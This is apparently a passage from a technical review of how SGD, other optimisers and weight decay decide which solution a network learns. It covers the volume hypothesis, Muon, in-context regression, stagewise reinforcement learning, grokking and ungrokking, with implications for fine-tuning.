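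Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by arguing that if one function's region of parameter space is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, SGD probably reaches it from more starting points too. That argument is weak for regions of similar size. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, which weakens the bias, the functions common to both samples covered 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Test error was 5.8% for random sampling and 13.4% for the optimiser. Two ways to change a trained model, such as always answering in French or doing so only for cooking questions, could easily have regions too similar in size for size to determine which one SGD reaches.

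### Fitting the data without gradients

A more direct test is to train networks without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until a network classifies every training example correctly. They also used pattern search, which tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that help. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that generalise well fill more of the parameter space than those that don't, a claim now known as the volume hypothesis. Pattern search is weaker evidence for this than guess-and-check because, like SGD, it improves a network step by step from a starting point.

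The tests had to be small because guess-and-check needs many more draws as the number of images grows. One comparison in the slides for their talk uses 16 images from two classes. If a random network's labels were no better than coin tosses, guess-and-check would take about 65,000 draws on average to label all 16 images correctly, and over four billion for 32.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison with up to 32 examples and found that networks trained by SGD generalised better than those found by guessing. They attributed the earlier result to the choice of starting parameters and the way the loss was normalised. Widening the networks improved those trained by SGD but not those found by guessing, which points to a bias in the optimiser.

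Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the dataset explained the disagreement, since another group had found support for the volume hypothesis with much more data. They restricted weights to +1 and −1 and estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations it has already visited often. The strength of the avoidance needed to even out the visits reveals how common each combination is. The longest run took 645 hours. For their base network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

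| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 27.4 points to 6.7, and it also shrank in most of the other cases, which covered two more architectures and a second dataset. But accuracies have less room to differ as they rise, and the relative gap in errors grew. The random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. So these results don't settle whether gradients stop mattering once there is enough data.

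Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step, beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage over random sampling therefore doesn't seem to come from the randomness of SGD's batches.

Theory doesn't support a general conclusion either. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of matrices, if the width is large compared with the depth. Madhow and Wang's bound also weakens as the large network gets wider, though it still guarantees good generalisation with enough data.

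Even if volume predicts which basin of low loss training reaches, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that volume doesn't predict where popular optimisers stop inside a basin that is steeper in some directions than in others. This is a problem for the volume account of fine-tuning, because a brief fine-tune may never leave the basin where it starts.

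### Muon and the order of learning

Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that optimisers such as Adam partly cancel the uneven map from parameters to functions, and so lose some of the benefit of its bias towards simple functions. Muon, a newer optimiser, shows more clearly how much the choice of optimiser can matter. It rescales the update to each weight matrix so that the different directions in the update all have equal strength. Developers have used it for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4.

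In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) first analysed linear networks that start with very small weights. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data, slows down, and then learns the next strongest, so the rank of the solution grows step by step. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same rate.

They then trained networks on a task with seven input sources and seven output channels, which share one hidden weight matrix. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the right answer for each number is the same vector in every channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. The network trained by SGD also worked on the other 35 pairings, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, which matches the size of the task.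 The network trained by the simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank, and it failed on the new pairings because it had memorised each training pairing separately.

This is better evidence for the conjecture than the match in Mingard's experiment. Two solutions fitted the training data equally well, one was simpler by a stated measure (rank), and the optimiser determined which one the network learned. Mingard and colleagues found only small differences between optimisers, but they didn't test Muon, and their test images resembled the training images, which makes differences between solutions harder to see.

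Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which it had not been trained on, nearly as well as steps of 2. The transformer trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. These tasks are very small, and Dragutinović and colleagues point out that plain SGD is still too unstable for training large models.

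In another of their experiments, each image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. SGD relied on the digit alone for longer than Muon did. As the pixel became brighter, SGD lost its advantage, and Muon did better at recognising digits without the pixel. A rule about one pixel is surely shorter than one about the shapes of digits, yet SGD learned the digits first when the pixel was faint. SGD favoured the feature with the stronger signal in the data, which is not always the one with the shorter description.

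### Low-hanging fruit

A network that learns strong features first can still learn more than one of them. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior*, the write-up that likens SGD to a greedy search, predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will at least partly learn both. It tested this by combining each MNIST digit with a pattern that had the same label, so the network could classify the images either by reading the digits or by memorising the patterns. The network learned both solutions at comparable rates, in separate modules.

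The second solution remains useful because the first is imperfect. Suppose each module is certain and correct on 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and that their failures are independent. Either module alone has an average loss of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 nats. Together they guess on only 1% of images, so the loss falls to 0.023. SGD can therefore reduce the loss by adding the second module even when the first already gets 91% of the images right. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that damaged the pattern module but preserved the digit module, the loss of the whole network rose, as this calculation predicts.

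The experiment seems to conflict with *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias*, in which networks ignored the more complex of two usable features. The results probably differ because those features were not equally hard to learn, and the write-up expects a network to learn both solutions only if they are about equally hard. But the greedy account has trouble explaining why circuits often formed in pairs or triples in a network that learned modular addition, since a purely greedy search should usually find them one at a time.

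If SGD works this way in fine-tuning, it may produce a mixture of changes rather than the simplest one, as it does in the linear toy model of the French example.

### When a shortcut stops being worth it

How much data a network needs before it moves from a simple feature to a more complex one is a question that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer with description length. They treat learning as compression: the total cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples. This has the same form as the free-energy formula, except that the penalty for complexity is a fixed cost instead of λ·log n. A complex feature becomes worthwhile when

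N > (extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per example).

For example, if a complex feature costs 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.5 bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of digits that a network had to sort into small and large. The colour of each digit was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more accurate, but the network had to memorise a bank of patterns to use it. They trained networks from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature across the test images. In the colour experiments, networks moved from using colour to using digit shape as the dataset grew. In the watermark experiments, networks moved from digit shape to watermarks, so more data made them less robust. Across all the variations, the predicted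 and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks needed more data to switch when the watermark bank was larger, as predicted, and less when the colours were noisier. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

The high correlation is impressive, but the prediction depends on how networks learn. Marty and colleagues estimated a feature's description length by training networks on growing datasets in which only that feature was informative, and adding up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will use when it has several, but not that networks prefer short descriptions in any sense unrelated to training.

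### When the start is not random

Mingard and colleagues measured SGD's probabilities as averages over random starting points, but fine-tuning starts from one particular model. Drawing new parameters at random would also lose nearly everything that model can do, so only the volume of parameter space near the original model could be relevant. None of the random-sampling experiments measured that volume.

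The step-by-step learning in the Muon analysis also depends on starting with weights near zero, which a pretrained model doesn't have. LoRA may be a partial exception, because its added term normally starts at zero. The greedy argument applies more easily to pretrained models, since it requires only a current solution and an easy way to improve it.

Pretraining also changes which solutions need little additional information. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains much of the information that a complex solution needs, and so can reach that solution with fewer examples. If pretraining cut the extra 5,000 bits in the example above to 500, the switch to the complex solution would come at 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. Marty and colleagues trained all their networks from random parameters, so this is a conjecture that only fine-tuning experiments can test.

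## A transformer that learns a general method and then drops it

Marty and colleagues' networks moved from simple features to complex ones as the dataset grew, but a network can also make this kind of move within a single training run. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that first learn a general method and then replace it with one specialised to their training data. They explain the switch by the free-energy trade-off, which favours the general method early in training because it has a lower LLC, and the specialised method later because it has a lower loss. Their transformers have 2.65 million parameters, compared with 18 in the toy model of superposition.

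### Two methods for one problem

The problem is called in-context linear regression. Each training sequence has a hidden vector t of eight numbers, called a task. The sequence consists of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The transformer has to predict each y from the earlier pairs and the new x. It never sees t, so it has to infer the task from those pairs while its weights stay fixed.

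Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence uses one of them, picked at random. A model can then predict y well in two ways.

One is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X contains the earlier x vectors, Y the earlier y values, and σ² is the variance of the noise (0.125 here). This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It ignores which M tasks are in the training set, so it works just as well on new ones.

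The other is to memorise the M tasks and take a weighted average of them. Task tₘ gets a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

so tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly count for almost nothing. For any finite M, no other predictor has a lower average loss on the training distribution. Ridge is the best predictor if every sequence has a fresh task.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the only training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.6. The memorising predictor estimates t as almost exactly 1, because −1 fits so badly. Ridge estimates 0.6/1.125, or about 0.53. The memorising predictor is therefore far better than ridge if the sequence comes from the training task t = 1, but far worse if it comes from a new task with t = 0.5.

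On training tasks, the two methods differ most in the first few predictions, when there are too few pairs to determine the eight unknown numbers. The difference shrinks as M grows, because an average over very many Gaussian tasks is close to the ridge estimate.

### What the transformers learned

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one with a fresh task for every sequence (M = ∞). All started from the same random weights and trained with Adam for 150,000 steps, using 1,024 new sequences at each step. The researchers measured each network's loss on new tasks to see which method it was using, because ridge does well on new tasks and the memorising predictor does badly.

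| Training tasks (M) | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

Up to M = 128, the final network approximated the memorising predictor. With very few tasks, it approached that predictor directly. From M = 16 to M = 128, its loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge, then rose again as the network specialised. From M = 362 upwards, the network learned ridge and kept it.

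The detour also appeared in the networks' outputs on a task they had all trained on. Carroll and colleagues reduced these outputs to their main directions of variation, one of which roughly separated ridge from the memorising predictor. At intermediate M, the outputs curved towards ridge before turning away. Even random motion can produce curves in this kind of analysis, so the researchers relied on it only because the loss on new tasks showed the same pattern. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly.

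### A switch that comes later with more tasks

By Watanabe's formula, the region around ridge has more posterior weight as long as n/log n is smaller than the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. With very few tasks, memorising them should be simpler and more accurate than ridge, so there is no reason to expect training to pass through ridge first. Adding tasks should make the memorising solution more complex and also reduces its advantage in loss, and both effects delay the switch from ridge to memorising.

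Suppose, for illustration, that ridge has an LLC lower by 20 and a loss higher by 0.01 nats per example. The switch then comes at about 19,800 examples. If adding tasks doubles the difference in LLC and halves the difference in loss, the switch comes at about 91,400 examples. Each training step uses new sequences, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps, and with enough tasks the switch would come after training has ended.

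Carroll and colleagues checked both parts of the explanation. The difference in loss between the two ideal predictors did shrink as M grew. They estimated the LLC from the final networks, using those with large M to represent ridge and those with small M to represent memorising. The estimates for memorising networks rose with M and passed the ridge value at about the M where the detour first appeared. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the estimates could easily have crossed elsewhere or not at all.

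But above M = 32, the LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising, which nobody had predicted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly implement the memorising predictor. The plateau leaves part of the pattern unexplained, because networks took 4.6 times as many steps to begin leaving ridge at M = 128 as at M = 32. If the difference in LLC hardly changed over that range, the shrinking difference in loss would have to account for nearly all of the delay. The LLC estimates are also uncertain, since the sampler had not fully settled for some of the final networks with small M.

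Another weakness is that the formula compares two solutions on the same data, but the ridge value came from networks trained on many more tasks than the memorising ones. The final networks may also differ from the solutions that mattered earlier in training. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues therefore tracked the LLC during training. At the lower intermediate values of M, it jumped at about the time the network left ridge, as the explanation predicts. At the higher intermediate values, the jump was smaller or absent. The LLC fell in all the networks late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

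### Why did some networks keep ridge?

For any finite M, the memorising predictor has a lower loss than ridge, so according to the theory, the transformer should always switch from ridge to the memorising predictor eventually. For M = 362 and above, it never did. Carroll and colleagues left out the smaller terms of the free energy, but those could only change when the switch happens, not prevent it.

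They consider several explanations and don't settle on one. The network may be too small to implement the memorising predictor accurately, and smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds. Storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 numbers. Training may have been too short, but near the threshold the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at around 30,000 steps, which left 120,000 more for the network to specialise. The network may also have become harder to change. An earlier study of a similar transformer found that many of its internal weights collapsed towards zero around when the LLC falls. Another possibility is that SGD doesn't follow the posterior here.

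The training data never changed, and at every finite M, ridge had a slightly higher loss on it than the best possible solution. The network dropped ridge at M = 128, even though ridge is simple and general, but at M = 362 it kept ridge until training ended. If fine-tuning works similarly, a behaviour that slightly raises the loss could persist much longer than the free-energy formula predicts.

### Is ridge a separate solution?

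Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the same detour without the LLC. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of a general and a memorising predictor, with weights that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters, this model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, in linear regression and two other problems. Experiments also confirmed its prediction that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. These results support a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they do not specifically support the LLC as the measure of complexity.

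*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) poses a more fundamental challenge. It studies kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples and can't form new internal features or circuits. As the number of training examples grows, kernel regression learns the memorising predictor one polynomial degree at a time. It starts with the average training task and is close to ridge once it has learned the terms up to degree three. Higher-degree terms then pull its estimates towards the individual training tasks, so its error on new tasks rises again. On this account, ridge is a partly learned version of the memorising predictor, and the two never compete.

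Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers. When they removed the higher-order statistics that distinguish the training tasks from a Gaussian distribution, while keeping the number of tasks fixed, the transformers memorised substantially later. They conclude that memorisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are. Carroll and colleagues' explanation could accommodate this result if the more Gaussian tasks have a smaller difference in loss or a larger difference in LLC, but these differences would need to be measured.

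Results from another problem favour separate solutions. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), transformers learned to continue sequences generated by between 8 and 1,024 sets of random transition rules. Throughout training, their outputs stayed close to one of four ideal predictors, two general and two memorising, and their attention patterns also had clear interpretations. This doesn't rule out Turnbull and Simon's account of linear regression, where the change may be more gradual. The network learns something simpler first on either view, but the two views differ on whether it then abandons one method for another or just finishes learning the same one.

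### Reinforcement learning in stages

Watanabe's formula assumes a loss based on the probability of right answers, but reinforcement learning has no such loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret G is the best achievable average reward minus the policy's own average reward. The paper replaces the probability of the data with exp(−nGₙ(θ)), where Gₙ estimates the regret of a policy with parameters θ from n recorded episodes. Earlier policies produced these episodes, so the estimate weights each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

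They prove that the free energy of a region is then approximately nGₙ + λ·log n, where λ is the LLC computed from regret. The trade-off is therefore the same as before, with regret in place of loss.

The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same start. This holds, for example, if actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. The link between this posterior and SGD remains unproven, so Elliott and colleagues made only qualitative predictions. They expected training to move in sudden steps from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones, with the LLC rising at each step.

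Predicting the timing would be difficult in any case. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the difference in regret by ten and make n/log n at the switch ten times smaller. But Elliott and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales its steps and would largely cancel the change.

They tested the predictions with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks by a factor γ with each extra move. In a share α of the episodes, the cheese is at a random place, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most of the 25 runs went through three stages:

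| Stage | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped sharply between stages while the LLC rose, as predicted. But Elliott and colleagues chose these values of α and γ because both transitions occurred in the largest share of runs at those values. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, every network skipped the second stage. This is consistent with the theory, because a region of intermediate complexity may never have the most posterior weight.

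The order of the stages matters for AI safety. If training stops at the second stage, the mouse often walks to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, although it does well whenever the cheese is in the corner. Elliott and colleagues point out that training could likewise favour a policy the designers didn't want over the intended one, because the unwanted policy is simpler.

A rising LLC would be less interesting if it only reflected falling regret. The two were clearly not linearly related, but they could still have a nonlinear relationship. A better check used only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of the second and third stages are equally good. The estimated LLC still often spiked or changed slope when the network moved between these stages, but these estimates were much noisier.

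The timing of the transitions gives the theory mixed support. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of steps networks took to move from the first stage to the second. For α = 0.5, it gives about 670 steps at γ = 0.97 and 1,670 at γ = 0.99. This agrees with the theory, because a shorter route reduces regret by less when delays are penalised less. But a weaker incentive would probably also slow down many learning methods that have no preference for simplicity. The effect of α is harder to explain. By their reasoning, raising α, which places the cheese at random more often, should strengthen the incentive to leave the first stage, yet in their fit each increase of 0.1 in α delays the move by about 69 steps.

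The finding closest to the conjecture comes from the third stage. In every run, the estimated LLC gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. SGD seems to have moved towards simpler ways of computing the same behaviour when the alternatives performed about equally well. However, the overall size of the weights kept growing throughout training, so by that measure the later networks were more complex.

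## Memorising, generalising and going back

In the ridge experiment, transformers moved from a general method to one that relied on memorised tasks. Grokking is the reverse process, in which a network first memorises its training examples, gets unseen examples wrong for a long time, and then learns a rule that works on both.

Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer got nearly all its training pairs right by about step 800, when its test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

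The rule that these networks learn treats numbers as angles. The network turns a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and does the same with b. It then gives each possible answer c a logit (the score that determines the answer's probability) of

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over those k.

Every cosine is 1 for the right answer, because a + b − c is either 0 or 113, but some of the cosines are usually much smaller for a wrong answer. The network uses the same few components for every pair of inputs.

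Measured by description length, the network learns the more complicated solution first. An answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a table of 4,000 answers takes about 27,000 bits. The rule, written in Python as (a+b)%113, is nine characters long.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the late switch to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

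L(θ) + (α/2)·‖θ‖²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training pair right can still reduce L by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. That usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm ‖θ‖. If the rule is more efficient than the memorised table, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

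They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two circuits of adjustable strength. One, the general circuit, gave right answers everywhere, and the other only on the training data. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When it was less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

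The rule's efficiency shouldn't depend on the size of the training set, because the rule already gives the right answer for every new pair. A memorising circuit has to store each new pair, so it should become less efficient as the data grow. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that almost all of their logits came from the rule. To produce a logit of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when trained on more data, while the norm of the others stayed about the same. Efficiency varied a lot with the random seed, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

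There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, the memorising circuit is more efficient.

### Ungrokking

This leads to the prediction that a network that has learned the rule will go back to memorising if it then trains on fewer pairs than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

They took transformers trained to convergence on all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per size. The pairs kept their correct answers, so every subset was consistent with the rule.

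On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On the largest subsets, the networks kept the rule. On intermediate subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs (6% to 8% of the full set), some runs settled at a test accuracy of about 70%. The whole transition took place within a fourfold range of dataset sizes. The change was more gradual inside the networks, where the ratio of the rule's logits to the memorised ones changed steadily over six orders of magnitude.

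The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on final accuracy. Varma and colleagues had predicted this too, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more without changing which one needs the smaller norm. Networks also ungrokked on many of nine other tasks, and the transition usually didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking is good evidence that whether a behaviour survives further training can depend on how large its weights must be compared with those of an alternative, because researchers predicted the effect before they looked for it. But ungrokking is a problem for the conjecture that SGD prefers the simplest change. The network already got every remaining pair right, so the simplest change by distance, KL divergence or description length was no change. Training still replaced the general rule with memorised answers, because weight decay pulls weights towards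 zero rather than towards their original values.

Description length also predicts too small a critical size. The rule can be written in nine characters of Python, or 72 bits, so a table of answers is longer than the rule once it covers 11 or more pairs. The networks stopped using the rule even with hundreds of pairs, presumably because a transformer needs a much larger parameter norm to implement it than the short program suggests.

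Networks that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of 70%, more than twice as many as networks that already had the rule, so a behaviour can survive on data too limited to teach it. Varma and colleagues also found that, on small datasets, networks that started with the rule always ended at a lower training loss than those that started from random parameters. They conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

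Near the critical size, some networks ended up with a mixture. Of 200 networks trained from random parameters on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six reached only partial test accuracy. Others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before they generalised fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient version of the rule.

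### Does free energy explain the switch?

The circuit-efficiency account resembles the free-energy account, but its measure of complexity is parameter norm instead of the LLC. Weight decay acts like a Bayesian prior centred on zero, and the leading terms of Watanabe's formula don't include the prior. A table for fewer pairs probably also has a lower LLC, so the formula could be consistent with ungrokking. But Varma and colleagues didn't estimate the LLC, so their results don't show that it determines the outcome.

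In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on 40% of the pairs for p = 53 and estimated the LLC throughout, using only the training data. On average over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak during the long delay and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed in this period.

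This is what the free-energy account predicts for two solutions that fit equally well. The average curvature of the loss, an older measure of flatness, followed the LLC until the network had generalised and then rose, while the LLC kept falling. But Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing of the move to the optimiser rather than deriving it from the theory. Their estimates also varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so only the shape of the curve is informative.

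Cullen and colleagues' exact formulas don't yet support the claim that the generalising basin has the lower LLC. For a hidden layer of K neurons, they put the LLC of the memorising solution at no more than pK/2 and give K(3p − 1)/2 as a reference value for the generalising one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising solution has the higher figure. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first formula assumes a frozen hidden layer and so covers fewer parameters. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may have a lower LLC than their reference value. But the measured LLC of trained networks grew in proportion to width, as the second formula predicts. The measured fall in the LLC therefore fits the free-energy account, but the formulas didn't predict it.

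Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, proposed that the waiting time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which says that the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier molecules have to cross. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 to test the proposal, but only 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time had a negative slope against the change in free energy, but the fit was poor.

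Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, although the formula as written gives a positive one if the temperature is positive. More fundamentally, the study measured the difference in free energy between the two solutions, not the barrier between them. How long a ball takes to escape a hollow depends on the height of the rim, not the depth of the next valley. Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok may also have removed the longest waits. In a second test, on the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how the transitions were detected. So the study neither supports nor refutes the free-energy account. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barrier to future work.

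A long delay also doesn't show that the later solution is simpler. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a delayed, sudden drop in test error in linear networks that can't memorise their data. These networks get stuck at a rank-one solution until gradient noise moves them to a rank-two one, so the later solution is more complex.

### Large volumes and later damage

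Another test of the free-energy account is whether solutions that fill a large volume survive further training better. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared two small transformers that had learned addition modulo 67 perfectly. They trained one with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They found the other with a random walk like the one Pakman and colleagues used to measure volumes, picking it from the largest region at its level of loss. Both had the same parameter norm.

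They then trained both networks on the original training pairs plus 500 new examples written in new symbols, until the networks had memorised everything. Averaged over ten seeds, test accuracy on the original task ended at about:

| New examples | AdamW network | Large-volume network |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 75% | 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | 84% | 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | 97% | 100% |

The large-volume network kept more of the rule even though most of its weight matrices changed direction more. This would be expected if a large region leaves more room to move without losing the behaviour. But the ten seeds varied only the later training, so the comparison covers only one starting network of each kind. The large-volume network was also more complex by rank, with an effective rank of 97 in one attention matrix, compared with 2 in the AdamW network. So which network counts as simpler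 depends on whether one measures volume or rank.

### How much depends on weight decay?

Varma and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer without weight decay never learned the rule. But other researchers have seen networks grok without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

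*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives weight decay a different role, which is mainly to keep the network able to learn. Without it, a network that has memorised its data can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its weights, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. Eventually, rounding errors in the probabilities stop it from learning. This could explain why networks without weight decay fail to grok, but it doesn't obviously explain why grokked networks lose the rule below a certain dataset size.

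Weight decay also affects the wait. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a delay proportional to

(1/ηα) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²),

where θ_mem and θ_gen are the parameters after memorising and after generalising. In their experiments, the ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηα = 0.001, the expression gives about 2,000 to 3,350 steps, up to a constant factor, and halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The inverse relation to weight decay fitted their runs well (R² = 0.97). In the 384 configurations that Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared, weight decay had a weaker effect, and doubling it shortened the time to generalise by only about a third. Doubling the training data cut that time by about three quarters.

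However, a falling norm doesn't seem to be necessary for grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm fixed and networks still grokked, though the delay grew exponentially with the norm over much of the range. Truong and colleagues found that plain SGD never grokked at settings where AdamW did so reliably, because the weight decay was too strong for SGD to memorise the data first. Most of the evidence from grokking comes from AdamW with weight decay, so it may not carry over to plain SGD.

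Networks can lose the rule even when the data stay the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), a network without weight decay learned to generalise and then lost the ability after about ten million steps on its original training set. In a similar experiment in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a weight decay of 0.01 kept test accuracy near its peak for a long time.

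In fine-tuning, weight decay affects whether a model keeps behaviours that the new data don't test. Parameters that don't affect the new loss stay where they are without weight decay, but AdamW with weight decay multiplies them by 1 − ηα at every step, where η is the learning rate and α is the weight decay coefficient. At the settings Varma and colleagues used (η = 0.001 and α = 1), an unused weight would shrink to less than 1% of its size in 5,000 steps. With η = 0.00001 and α = 0.01, it would lose only 0.1% in 10,000 steps. An untested behaviour could therefore disappear in the first case and barely change in the second. In LoRA, weight decay normally applies only to the added matrices, so it pulls the model towards its original weights rather than towards zero.

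## What fine-tuning alters inside a small model

A network that stops doing something after further training may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it, and its outputs don't show which. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of small transformers to find out. Their main experiment is also one of the few in which a trained model could fit new data in two ways and the researchers could tell which one it had learned.

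### Counting one letter by counting another

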